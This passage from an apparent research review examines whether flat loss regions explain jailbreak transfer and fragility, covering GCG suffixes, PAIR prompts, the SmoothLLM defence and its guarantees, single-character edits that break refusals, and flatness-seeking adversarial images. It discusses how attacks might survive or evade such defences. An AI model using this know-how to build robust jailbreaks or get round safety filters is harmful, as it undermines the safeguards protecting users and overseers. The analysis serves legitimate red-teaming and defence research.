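| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | about 10,000 |

In larger networks, the same rescaling divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by a² and multiplies the second layer's block by a². Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is arbitrarily large.

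Other definitions of flatness have problems too. If flatness means the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low, every minimum in these networks is infinitely flat, because the weights can move along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 forever. If sharpness means the largest rise within a fixed radius, shrinking the first layer brings its weights within that radius of zero, where the network gives the same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem with a version of this second measure by Keskar and colleagues that searches only a random subspace.

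Dinh and colleagues showed that a network can be sharp and still generalise well. They did not show that ordinary training ends at weights as lopsided as 100 and 0.01, and they acknowledge that, among minima found in practice, those that generalised well tended to be flatter. Their result rules out sharpness as a general explanation of poor generalisation, but the two could still be correlated among the networks that training produces.

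### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, responded with a measure that takes the size of the weights into account. For one chosen layer, let wₛ be row s of its weight matrix, and let Hₛₜ contain the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to rows s and t. Relative flatness is

κ = Σₛ,ₜ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ · tr(Hₛₜ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of rows and ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ is their inner product. Despite the name, a lower κ means a flatter minimum. Multiplying the layer by a multiplies the inner products by a² and divides the second derivatives by a², so κ does not change. In the two-weight example, the second layer's κ is w₂² · w₁² = 1 in every row of the table. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a shorter workshop paper, uses the same idea by multiplying the curvature by the squared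 norm of the weights.

The connection to generalisation rests on a simple identity. Let φ be the features a layer receives from the layers before it, and w its weight matrix. For any matrix A,

w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ.

A proportional change in the features has the same effect as a proportional change in the weights. If the loss stays low under such changes to the weights, it also stays low for inputs whose features lie near those of the training examples.

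For this to help on new data, the training examples must be representative, so that new inputs fall near them in feature space, and the correct labels must be locally constant, meaning that inputs with nearby features have the same label. The generalisation gap is then at most roughly δ²κ/(2m), where m is the number of features and δ is the relative size of the neighbourhood.

Petzka and colleagues tested the second condition on artificial data. As they reduced the separation between classes, the correlation between relative flatness and the generalisation gap weakened and then vanished. They also trained 110 networks in different ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Relative flatness correlated with the gap more strongly than the Hessian trace, the size of the weights and two other measures did. One of those two, the Fisher–Rao norm, is also unaffected by rescaling but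 had the weakest correlation of all, so removing the dependence on scale is not enough to make a measure predictive.

### Correlations that disappear when models are pooled

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether sharpness measures that are unaffected by rescaling the weights predict generalisation in larger, more modern networks. They mainly used adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size. They tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error are highly correlated, and a weak one, that the flattest models generalise well even if some sharp models do too. They compared networks only with others that had the same architecture and training data, since a difference in either would change the loss surface.

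The correlation coefficient is the share of all network pairs in which the sharper network has the higher test error, minus the share in which it has the lower, so flatness theories predict a value near 1.

| Networks | What differed between them | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers, trained on ImageNet photographs | Augmentation, dropout and other settings | Near zero or negative |
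| 72 CLIP image models, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, length of training and other settings | Not predictive on ImageNet, negative on altered image sets |
| 50 BERT language models, fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
| 200 ResNets, trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM radius, augmentation and mixup | Strong within subgroups, 0.30 or −0.36 overall |
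| 200 vision transformers, trained on CIFAR-10 | The same | No strong positive correlation even within subgroups |

The two overall figures for the ResNets come from the measure with and without a correction for output scale. For the CIFAR-10 experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues kept only networks with a training error of 1% or less, so differences in test error nearly matched differences in the generalisation gap. The BERT models' error rates ranged from 45% to 95% on one test, so a lack of variation does not explain the poor result for BERT.

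The ResNet result shows how pooling can hide or reverse a correlation. The subgroups differed in augmentation, which alters training images at random, and in mixup, which blends them. Suppose two networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1 and 2 and test errors of 10% and 12%, and two trained with augmentation have sharpness 3 and 4 and errors of 5% and 7%. The sharper network has the higher error in both within-group pairs but the lower error in all four between-group pairs, so the overall correlation is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33.

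The learning rate may confound the CLIP result. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate tends to produce flatter networks, but it also damages features that CLIP learned from a much larger dataset. Those features help on unusual images, so the flatter networks do worse on those images.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also analysed a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest of those values. Even in this simple model, the better guide to generalisation depends on the data. The sum is a good guide if only a few inputs matter, and the maximum is better suited to cases where many do.

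### Sharper networks that do better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, controlled more tightly for differences in training. They trained networks from the same ten sets of initial weights, with the same order of training examples, and changed only the regularisation, meaning techniques intended to reduce overfitting. These are some of their averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where a higher κ means a sharper minimum:

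| Training | Relative flatness κ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35 | 72.0% |
| SAM | 75 | 79.4% |
| Augmentation | 2,903 | 88.6% |
| Augmentation and SAM | 4,971 | 90.8% |

The flattest networks did worst, and SAM made the minima sharper by this measure. SAM lowers the loss at the worst nearby point, which does not guarantee lower curvature by every measure. The pattern had exceptions. A very small SAM radius gave networks that were flatter and slightly more accurate than the baseline, and a very large one gave sharp networks with an accuracy of only 63%.

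Part of the difference in κ may come from how completely the networks fitted their training data. The reported gaps imply a training accuracy of about 100% for the baseline, 99% with augmentation and 98% with augmentation and SAM. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its outputs drives both the loss and the sharpness towards zero without changing any answer. The baseline networks could therefore look flat because they are very confident on their training data. This explanation is less convincing for SAM alone, which also reached about 100% training accuracy, although its training loss could still have differed from the baseline's.

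An experiment with artificial data supports the view that sharpness partly reflects the margin. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate two concentric circles of points, then moved the circles closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the space between the classes shrank. Networks that had memorised random labels were sharper still. A sharp minimum can thus result from overfitting or from a problem that requires a tight boundary, though the researchers leave the causal relationships open.

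Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, defend flatness with another measure that does not depend on scale. They use the Fisher information matrix G, which describes how much a network's predicted probabilities change as its weights move, and define

S = tr(G⁻¹H).

A smooth change of coordinates transforms G and H in the same way at a minimum, so its effects cancel. But the definition requires G to have an inverse. In the two-weight example, moving along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 does not change any prediction, so G is zero in that direction and has no inverse. Dinh and colleagues had already noted this problem for ReLU networks. Ahmed and colleagues assume in their theory that G has an inverse. In their experiments they use only the diagonal of G plus a small constant, which they acknowledge makes the measure only approximately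 invariant.

Their results give little reason to prefer the new measure. On MNIST, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased S about 185-fold and lowered test accuracy from 98.5% to 97.7%. The ordinary Hessian trace rose about 180-fold, so it would have served just as well. In the learning-rate comparison on CIFAR-10, the least accurate network, at 61%, had the lowest S, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They also say that flatter minima have a tighter theoretical bound on the generalisation gap, but S is in the denominator of their formula, so the bound becomes looser as S falls.

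### Which objections apply to prompts

Rescaling two hidden layers does not affect sharpness over a prompt's embeddings, because the model still computes the same function from embeddings to outputs and so the derivatives with respect to the embeddings stay the same. Rescaling does affect prompt measures that shift the weights, such as the one by Shen and colleagues, and it can reverse which of two prompts ranks as sharper on the same model. Suppose prompt A has gradient norms of 3 and 1 in two neighbouring layers, and prompt B has 1 and 2. A's combined norm is larger, at 3.2 against 2.2. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 2 and dividing the second's by 2 halves the first gradient and doubles the second. The combined norms are now 2.5 for A and 4.0 for B, although the model responds to both prompts exactly as before.

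Embedding measures face a similar objection. Dinh and colleagues note that the gradient with respect to an input depends on the coordinates used for that input, and that preprocessing can change it greatly. The following example is this reference's own derivation. Many transformers keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding e, and each block adds something to it:

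h₀ = e, hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(N(hₗ)), output scores = U·N(h_last).

Here Fₗ is a block of the network, U is the output layer, and N is a normaliser that rescales the vector to a standard size, so N(10h) = N(h). Multiplying the embeddings and everything each block adds to the stream by 10 makes every h ten times as large, but every N(h) stays the same, and so do the output scores.

If e′ = 10e is the new embedding, the new loss is L′(e′) = L(e′/10). By the chain rule, its gradient is a tenth of the old one and its Hessian is a hundredth.

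| Quantity | After rescaling |
|---|---|
| Model's response to any text | Unchanged |
| Gradient norm in embedding space | Divided by 10 |
| Hessian eigenvalues in embedding space | Divided by 100 |
| Embedding length times gradient norm | Unchanged |
| Effect of changing a character | Unchanged |

The derivation requires a normaliser before every block and before the output layer. U must also be separate from the embedding table, because otherwise multiplying the embeddings by 10 would also multiply the output scores by 10. In practice N includes a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The rescaling has the same effect as dividing that constant by 100, so the outputs may change very slightly.

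A uniform factor like this does not change which of two prompts is sharper on the same model, but it matters when comparing sharpness between models or applying one detection threshold to several of them. Gradients around prompts could be ten times as large on one model as on another only because its embeddings are smaller. Multiplying the gradient norm by the length of the embedding corrects for this, much as relative flatness does for weights. Counting how often character changes break a prompt avoids the problem.

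The identity behind relative flatness also suggests when a flat prompt should transfer. Suppose a target model is identical to the source except that it turns each embedding e into e + Ae before processing it. The target then responds to the original prompt exactly as the source would to the prompt with shifted embeddings. If the attack loss on the source stays low for all shifts of that size, the jailbreak transfers. Flatness on the source does not guarantee success against targets that differ in other ways.

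An attack automatically meets Petzka and colleagues' condition about labels, because the desired outcome is compliance on every model. Their other condition, representativeness, is harder to meet, because a single source model is a very small sample of the possible targets. The description-length argument has the same weakness, since even a prompt that takes few bits to specify may depend on a peculiarity of its source model.

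Pooling creates the same problem for jailbreak prompts, because optimised and written prompts differ in length, readability and margin, just as the ResNets differed in augmentation and mixup. Flatter suffixes might transfer better than sharper ones within a single attack method, but the correlation could vanish or reverse across all jailbreaks. The correlation could also appear only in the pooled data, if written prompts happened to be both flatter and more transferable for unrelated reasons. A study would have to report the correlation within each attack method as well as overall to distinguish these cases.

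## Whether optimised jailbreaks are more fragile than written ones

If optimised prompts sit in sharper regions than written ones, changing a few characters should break a larger share of the optimised prompts. Experimental results on GCG suffixes and PAIR prompts are consistent with this prediction. But the difference in fragility has several possible causes besides the loss landscape, and none of the experiments includes jailbreaks written by people.

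### Random edits to adversarial suffixes

SmoothLLM, the defence by Robey and colleagues, grew out of an observation about GCG suffixes for two open chat models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Unedited, the suffixes succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about 51% of requests to Llama 2. The researchers then changed 5% to 20% of the characters in each suffix, in one of three ways:

- An insert edit adds a random character after each of several randomly chosen positions.
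- A swap edit replaces randomly chosen characters with random ones.
- A patch edit replaces an unbroken run of characters with random ones.

The success rate at least halved at nearly every level of editing. How far it fell when 10% of the characters changed is less clear, because Robey and colleagues report a rate below 1% for insert and patch edits in their text, but for swap edits in their figure caption. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a later account of the same work, repeats the version in the text.

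In another test that helps settle this, they made two copies of each prompt, edited 10% of the characters in each, and counted the attack as successful only if both copies produced a jailbreak.

| Model | No edits | Insert | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama 2 | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

A single edited copy must succeed at least as often as two copies do together. On Vicuna, single copies with swap edits therefore succeeded between 13.9% and 37% of the time, where 37% is the square root of 0.139. All six results for edited prompts rule out a single-copy rate below 1%. Patch edits also did the least damage on both models, which is evidence against the version in the text. The 1% figure fits another result in the paper, for swap edits combined with a vote over more than six copies.

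The judge affects these rates too. Robey and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success for GCG. After heavy editing, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and the judge counted this as a jailbreak. With four copies or fewer, changing 20% of the characters sometimes gave a higher measured success rate than changing a smaller share. The judge therefore probably made the suffixes look less fragile than they were at high levels of editing.

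### A majority vote over edited copies

SmoothLLM makes N copies of an incoming prompt, edits q% of the characters in each, and gets the model's answer to every copy. A judge marks each answer as a jailbreak or not. The majority decides the verdict, a tie counts as no jailbreak, and the user receives one of the answers that match the verdict. The defence edits the whole prompt because the position of any suffix is unknown.

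Let α be the probability that one edited copy fails as an attack. The edits are independent, so the number of failed copies follows a binomial distribution, and the defence succeeds with probability

P = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

| α | 2 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
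| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

If α is 0.8, ten copies stop the attack almost every time. If α is 0.4, most edited copies still work, and a larger vote reflects that majority more reliably. Below one half, adding copies therefore helps the attacker. (Two copies do better than ten at α = 0.4 only because ties go to the defence.)

To obtain a guarantee, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix S is k-unstable. In full, this means that for every string S′ of the same length,

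the attack with S′ fails ⟺ d_H(S, S′) ≥ k,

where d_H is the Hamming distance. The suffix then sits in a pit with vertical walls, because every string fewer than k changes away must also work.

The value of α then follows from counting. Suppose a prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and the defence swaps M characters. The probability that exactly i of the swaps land in the suffix is

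C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

The June 2024 version of the paper has M instead of m_S in the first factor, which makes the probabilities far too small for long suffixes. With an alphabet of 100 characters, each swap also has a 1% chance of putting back the original character.

Prompts in the Llama 2 experiments averaged 168 characters, including a suffix of 96. If such a suffix is 5-unstable, swapping 5% of the prompt, or 8 characters, gives α = 0.51, and a vote over ten copies succeeds 66% of the time. Swapping 10%, or 16 characters, raises α to 0.99, and the vote almost never fails. The guarantee is very sensitive to the number of swaps when k is close to the number of swaps that land in the suffix.

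Strict k-instability is implausible. If two suffixes of equal length both jailbreak the model for the same request and differ in at least k places, neither is k-unstable. An attacker might well find such a pair by running the search twice from different starting points.

### What the edits cost, and an attack on the defence

The edits also make ordinary questions harder to answer. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects with two options per question, Robey and colleagues found these accuracies with 20 copies:

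| Model | Undefended | 2% swap | 5% swap | 5% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 76.7% | 69.2% | 64.3% | 70.3% |
| Vicuna | 77.4% | 70.7% | 66.1% | 71.9% |

They describe the defended and undefended scores on OpenBookQA, a science test, as particularly close, which is fair for 2% edits. With 5% swap edits and 20 copies, however, Llama 2 fell from 33.8% to 24.8% and Vicuna from 33.1% to 23.2%, about the score expected from guessing among four options. Swap edits damaged both attacks and ordinary questions more than patch edits did, so part of their effect on attacks may come from making the whole prompt harder to understand.

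Robey and colleagues also describe a variant of the defence that let the model score as well on an instruction-following test as it did with no defence. The variant treats a prompt as an attack only if every edited copy produces a jailbreak, and otherwise answers the unedited prompt. As described, this would let fragile attacks through, because their edited copies fail and the model then answers the original attack. But the reported attack success rates are about as low as with the standard defence, so the description may omit a step.

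A defence based on fragility would be much less useful if attackers could easily find flat suffixes, which keep working after small edits. GCG cannot search against SmoothLLM directly, because SmoothLLM's random edits and vote have no usable gradient. The researchers instead optimised suffixes against an approximate version that perturbs tokens rather than characters. These suffixes were no stronger against the real defence than ordinary ones. This is some evidence that flat suffixes are hard to find, but the search used only one method and a different kind of edit from the real defence. An attack that needs no gradients could search against SmoothLLM directly.

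The headline claim is that SmoothLLM cuts GCG's success rate below 1% on seven models, but on two of them the rate was already low. Before any defence, suffixes made on Vicuna succeeded only 1.3% of the time on Claude 1 and 1.6% on Claude 2. In the 2025 journal version, Robey and colleagues claim only "improved robustness" across a range of models.

### A certificate without a sharp cutoff

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption behind the original guarantee. They changed growing numbers of characters in GCG suffixes on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate never dropped abruptly to zero. It followed a curve of the form

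success after i changes ≈ a·e^(−bi) + c,

where b sets how fast the attack decays and c is the rate at which it levels off. Their fitted curves for Llama 2 give these values:

| Characters changed | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 17% |
| 5 | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | 1% | 6% |

The curves are only approximate for very small edits. With no edits they should agree, but the swap curve gives 31% and the patch curve gives 21%.

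Kumarappan and Mehrotra explain the exponential shape by supposing that a suffix depends on a few critical characters. If each change has probability p of hitting one, the attack still works after i changes with probability (1 − p)ⁱ. The fitted value of b implies p = 0.31 for swap edits and 0.11 for patch edits. Patch edits may do less damage partly because ten neighbouring characters often belong to only a few tokens, whereas ten scattered ones can damage many.

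On this account, the loss around a suffix is sharp in some directions and flat in others, much like the sharp minima that Keskar and colleagues found in network training. Changing a critical character breaks the attack, but changing another may have almost no effect.

The new certificate replaces the vertical wall with a probability. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if

P(jailbreak | at least k suffix characters changed) ≤ ε.

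This definition relaxes the original assumption by letting the attack still work after up to a share ε of the edits that change k or more characters. It also covers only the random edits that the defence makes, rather than every possible string, so a second working suffix elsewhere no longer contradicts it. It sets no condition on edits that change fewer than k characters.

The probability that one copy fails is then at least

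α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(the edits change at least k suffix characters).

In one of the paper's examples, a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix that is (6, 0.05)-unstable, and the defence swaps 10% of the prompt's characters. The 24 swaps hit at least six suffix characters 98% of the time, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93. With ten copies, the vote formula then gives a more than 99.9% chance of stopping the attack.

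That figure depends on ε being right for the particular suffix. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from average success rates over many prompts. Suppose 5% of edited copies succeed on average because one suffix in 20 is completely robust and the rest always fail. Every copy of the robust suffix gets through, however many copies the defence makes, so the defence stops 95% of attacks rather than 99.9%. A reliable certificate would need to account for how fragility varies between suffixes, as well as its average.

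### PAIR prompts under the same edits

Robey and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM against PAIR, which uses written prompts. They report that it halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it 29-fold on GPT-3.5. These figures come from the best-performing of several combinations of N and q. The two attacks are not directly comparable in these results because PAIR was judged with Llama Guard and GCG with the refusal-phrase rule.

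A separate comparison tested both attacks on the same requests with the same judge, using ten copies and editing 5% of the characters. The numbers are success rates in percent.

| Attack and defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, undefended | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 |
| GCG, undefended | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

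Only Vicuna and GPT-3.5 are useful for comparing the two attacks, because GCG rarely worked on the other models to begin with. On Vicuna, PAIR kept 57% of its original success rate and GCG kept 2%. On GPT-3.5, PAIR kept 16% and GCG kept 3%. PAIR's sixfold drop on GPT-3.5 is much smaller than the 29-fold drop in the headline result.

The vote exaggerates the difference in fragility between PAIR and GCG prompts. If every successful prompt from one attack were equally fragile, then with ten copies, PAIR's 57% on Vicuna would mean that a single edited copy works about 58% of the time, and GCG's 2% would mean that one works about 24% of the time. The ratio between the attacks is 2.4 for a single copy and about 33 after the vote. Real prompts vary in fragility, so these single-copy rates are only illustrative, but claim 1 concerns the difference before the vote.

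Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured single prompts and also found PAIR more robust than GCG. As they changed more characters, PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher. They attribute this to a GCG suffix needing a precise sequence of characters, whereas a PAIR prompt works through its meaning, which survives a few typing errors.

PAIR's prompts are not uniformly robust, however, as the large fall on GPT-3.5 shows. Robey and colleagues also tried a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. It reduced PAIR's success from 76% to 15% on GPT-3.5, but only from 82% to 81% on Vicuna. The prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 may therefore have included unusual text. If so, even one attack method can produce "written" prompts of quite different kinds.

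### Other explanations for the gap

SmoothLLM edits the whole prompt, including the request, so an attack can fail because the edits make the request unintelligible to the model. GCG suffixes also broke when only the suffix was edited, which leaves the request intact, so their fragility is real. In a PAIR prompt, the request is part of the prose, and almost any edit might damage it. That should make PAIR look more fragile than it is, so damage to the request does not explain why PAIR did better.

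Prompt length also matters, because a 5% edit changes 9 characters in a 180-character prompt and 30 in a 600-character one. Robey and colleagues edited a fixed percentage, which means more edits for longer prompts, while Kumarappan and Mehrotra counted individual characters, which favours longer prompts. PAIR was more robust by both measures, so length alone is unlikely to explain the gap, although neither comparison matches prompts by length.

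A harder problem is that none of these comparisons matches prompts by their probability of compliance before editing. A prompt that succeeds more reliably can look flatter on the same landscape, so PAIR's prompts may look flatter only because they lie further past the refusal boundary.

Character edits may also favour readable text in general. A reader can usually recover a misspelt word from the words around it, and language models often can too, but a meaningless suffix provides no such context. PAIR's advantage may therefore come from the redundancy of ordinary language, which also protects harmless prompts. A PAIR prompt that survives typing errors might still fail after a paraphrase that removes its persuasive framing. Paraphrasing cannot preserve the meaning of a GCG suffix, because the suffix has none.

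The two attacks also involve very different amounts of search. GCG's default settings use about 256,000 queries to the model for one suffix. PAIR needs far fewer, as "twenty queries" in its paper's title suggests. A longer search has more opportunity to exploit small peculiarities of the source model, so heavy optimisation could make even readable text fragile. To test this, a researcher could run one method for different lengths of time and compare the fragility of successful prompts that have equal margins.

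The biggest gap in the evidence is that neither Robey and colleagues nor Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested human-written jailbreaks. A language model writes PAIR's prompts, so their robustness is a poor guide to that of a role-play that someone wrote and shared online. Neither study matched optimised and written prompts for request, length and margin, and the target models in both date from 2023 or earlier. Claim 1 therefore has support from comparisons of GCG with PAIR on older models under character edits, but these studies did not test it on human-written jailbreaks or on text models from 2025 and 2026.

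### One character can also break a refusal

Jailbreaks are not the only prompts whose outcome changes after a tiny edit. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, gave models 100 plain harmful requests and added a single space to the input. They put it at the end of the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds the user's message, just before the model begins its answer. These are some of the shares of answers that their judge counted as harmful:

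| Model | Without the space | With the space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 1% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

The judge looked for refusal phrases, and its verdicts matched a manual check on 74 of 80 answers. Closed models were also sensitive to some single characters. Claude 3.5's rate rose from 0% to as much as 33%, and GPT-3.5's from 19% to as much as 58%.

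The researchers trace the effect to how tokenisers handle spaces. A space is usually part of the token for the following word, so a separate space token is fairly rare in training text and most often comes before a number. After the extra space, several models began their answers with a number, as if starting a list, rather than a refusal. The most likely next tokens with and without the space overlapped very little in the models it affected, but were almost the same in Llama 2 and Llama 3.

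Refusals can therefore also lie close to the boundary, at least under this change. A steep region around a suffix could partly reflect how firmly the model refuses, rather than how the attacker found the suffix. Two differences between models are consistent with this. The extra space had no effect on Llama 2, and in the two-copy test, GCG suffixes for Llama 2 lost a larger share of their success than those for Vicuna 13B. Attacks on a model that refuses firmly may only just cross the boundary, so smaller changes could make them fail.

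The comparison is limited because Lin, Brown and colleagues added a character right where the answer begins, which users of a chat service normally cannot edit. They also chose the character, whereas SmoothLLM makes random changes throughout the user's text. A single well-placed character can have a large effect even if most random edits do nothing, so worst-case sharpness can be high when average sharpness is low.

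### The surface around optimised images

Researchers can examine the loss surface more closely with images, because pixels can change by small amounts. In *FORCE*, Lin and colleagues plotted the attack loss around a successful optimised image on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text. The loss was almost zero at that image. A pixel change of 0.03 in the direction that raises the loss pushed it above 0.28, which they report was enough to make the attack fail. A weight change of 0.0002 could have the same effect.

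These numbers are hard to interpret on their own. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.03 is about a quarter of the largest change the attack could make to a pixel, which is small but not negligible. By the formula in the paper, a loss of 0.28 still corresponds to a 76% chance that the model produces the exact compliant opening. The weight figure depends on how the model scales its weights, for the reasons Dinh and colleagues gave. There is also no matching plot for hand-made image jailbreaks.

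Other measurements in the study suggest where the steepness comes from. Lin and colleagues mixed the model's internal features for the jailbreak image with those for a natural image. The attack still worked with 40% natural features in layer 31, but it tolerated less than 10% in layer 11. They also removed bands of fine or coarse detail from the image at different stages of the search. After 150 to 250 steps, removing fine detail had little effect on the attack. By step 750, removing a single band of fine detail stopped it. The method stayed the same while the search grew longer, so this result supports the idea that extended optimisation makes an attack depend on fragile details.

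The apparent shape of the surface also depends on the loss. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* introduces UltraBreak, an image attack that replaces the usual loss with a semantic loss, which rewards answers close in meaning to the target. The researchers plotted both losses along two random directions in image space. The usual loss fluctuated sharply and had scattered low points, while the semantic loss was much smoother and its low points were clustered.

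Each plot is centred on a different image, optimised with the loss being plotted, so the plots do not compare the losses around the same image. The semantic loss equals 1 minus a cosine similarity, so it always lies between 0 and 2, whereas the usual loss can grow without limit. Some of the smoothness may come from this limited range, and the plots include no numerical measure of sharpness.

An optimised image also need not lie in an isolated region of low loss. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found two successful jailbreak images for Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open model, independently of each other and examined the images between them. Along a straight line, the loss rose to 5.26 near the middle, and only 12 of 21 evenly spaced images worked. The researchers then curved the path to keep the loss low. The loss on this path never exceeded 0.0001, and all 21 images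 worked.

The loss can rise steeply on either side of a connected path. In the earlier example of a network with two weights, the loss is zero everywhere along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 but can rise steeply to either side. Jailbreak images could similarly lie along a long, narrow valley. A random change to an image would then usually raise the loss, while a carefully chosen change could move the image a long way along the valley and leave the jailbreak just as successful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not measure how steeply the loss rises on either side of their path, so their result is evidence against isolated basins but does not show that the region is wide.

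## Flatness and the transfer of adversarial images

Researchers have tested the link between flatness and transfer, claim 2 of the hypothesis, mostly on image classifiers. An attack makes an adversarial image by adding a small change, called a perturbation, to the pixels of a photograph. The perturbation budget is the most that any colour value may change. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 16/255 allows a change of 0.063, and a budget of 4/255 allows 0.016.

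An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, so it tries to raise J, the classifier's loss on the correct label. Papers on these attacks therefore look for flat maxima of J, which are flat minima of the attack loss −J. A targeted attack is harder because the classifier has to output one chosen wrong label.

### How an attack can look for a flat peak

A basic attack climbs J on the source model in small steps within the budget. Flatness-seeking attacks also consider nearby images x + u, where x is the current adversarial image and u is a further small shift. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, sort these attacks by whether they look at the loss or its gradient, and at the worst neighbour or the average one. Three of the objectives are:

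- Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) maximises the lowest loss in the neighbourhood, min J(x + u).
- Penalised gradient norm (PGN), the method of *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), maximises J(x) − λ · max ‖∇J(x + u)‖, where λ sets the penalty for steep slopes.
- The flatness enhanced method (FEM) maximises the average loss, E[J(x + u)].

These objectives can rank images differently. Suppose image A has a loss of 10, with an average of 7 and a minimum of 2 in its neighbourhood, while image B has a loss of 6, with an average of 5.5 and a minimum of 5. A scores higher under the basic attack and FEM, and B scores higher under RAP. If the steepest slopes nearby are 8 for A and 1 for B, then under PGN B scores higher when λ is 1 (5 against 2) and A scores higher when λ is 0.1 (9.2 against 5.9).

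Qiu and colleagues' own method, Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF), starts from two aims: a high loss at the image and a low spread of losses around it. After some simplification, it maximises the average loss in the worst nearby patch:

max over x of min over v of E[J(x + v + u)].

Here v moves the centre of the patch and u ranges over the patch. The objective becomes RAP's if the patch shrinks to a point, and FEM's if v stays at zero. PGN is not a special case, because it penalises the slope of the loss rather than a low value.

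The simplification assumes that J is about the same at the image and at the patch's centre. But the search picks the worst centre it can find, which in the experiments can lie up to twice the attack's whole budget from the image. The assumption therefore presupposes much of the flatness that the method is supposed to produce. The simplified objective requires high loss over a wide area, which an attack can also achieve by making the peak higher.

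### Transfer gains in two comparisons

Qiu and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates for perturbations made on ResNet-50, a convolutional network (convnet). The targets are two other convnets, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), and a defence (HGD) that tries to remove the perturbation before classification. The comparison methods, MI and VNI, do not seek flatness. MI uses momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next, and VNI also reduces variation in the gradient.

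| Method | ResNet-101 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 93.3% | 50.5% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| VNI | 98.8% | 77.2% | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| RAP | 97.8% | 70.2% | 26.4% | 4.0% |
| PGN | 99.2% | 86.3% | 51.4% | 62.5% |
| FEM | 99.8% | 89.4% | 43.1% | 72.2% |
| MEF, 20 steps | 99.9% | 95.1% | 56.0% | 83.0% |

PGN, FEM and MEF transfer much better than MI. RAP beats MI on the three undefended targets but does far worse against HGD, and VNI beats RAP on all four targets without looking for flat regions. Transfer also depends heavily on the target, with MEF's success rate falling from nearly 100% on a larger version of the source to 56% on the transformer.

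Part of MEF's advantage over MI could come from extra computation. MI computes one gradient at each of ten steps, while the version of MEF in the table computes 20 gradients at each of 20 steps, or 400 in all. Comparing MEF with PGN is fairer because both use 400 gradients. MEF succeeded 94.8% of the time and PGN 88.2%, averaged over 28 pairs of source and target.

A second comparison ranks the methods differently. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, made perturbations on five surrogates together and tested them on 31 targets. These are their average success rates:

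| Method | Any wrong label, budget 4/255 | One chosen label, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic attack | 22.2% | 1.8% |
| MI | 30.1% | 1.9% |
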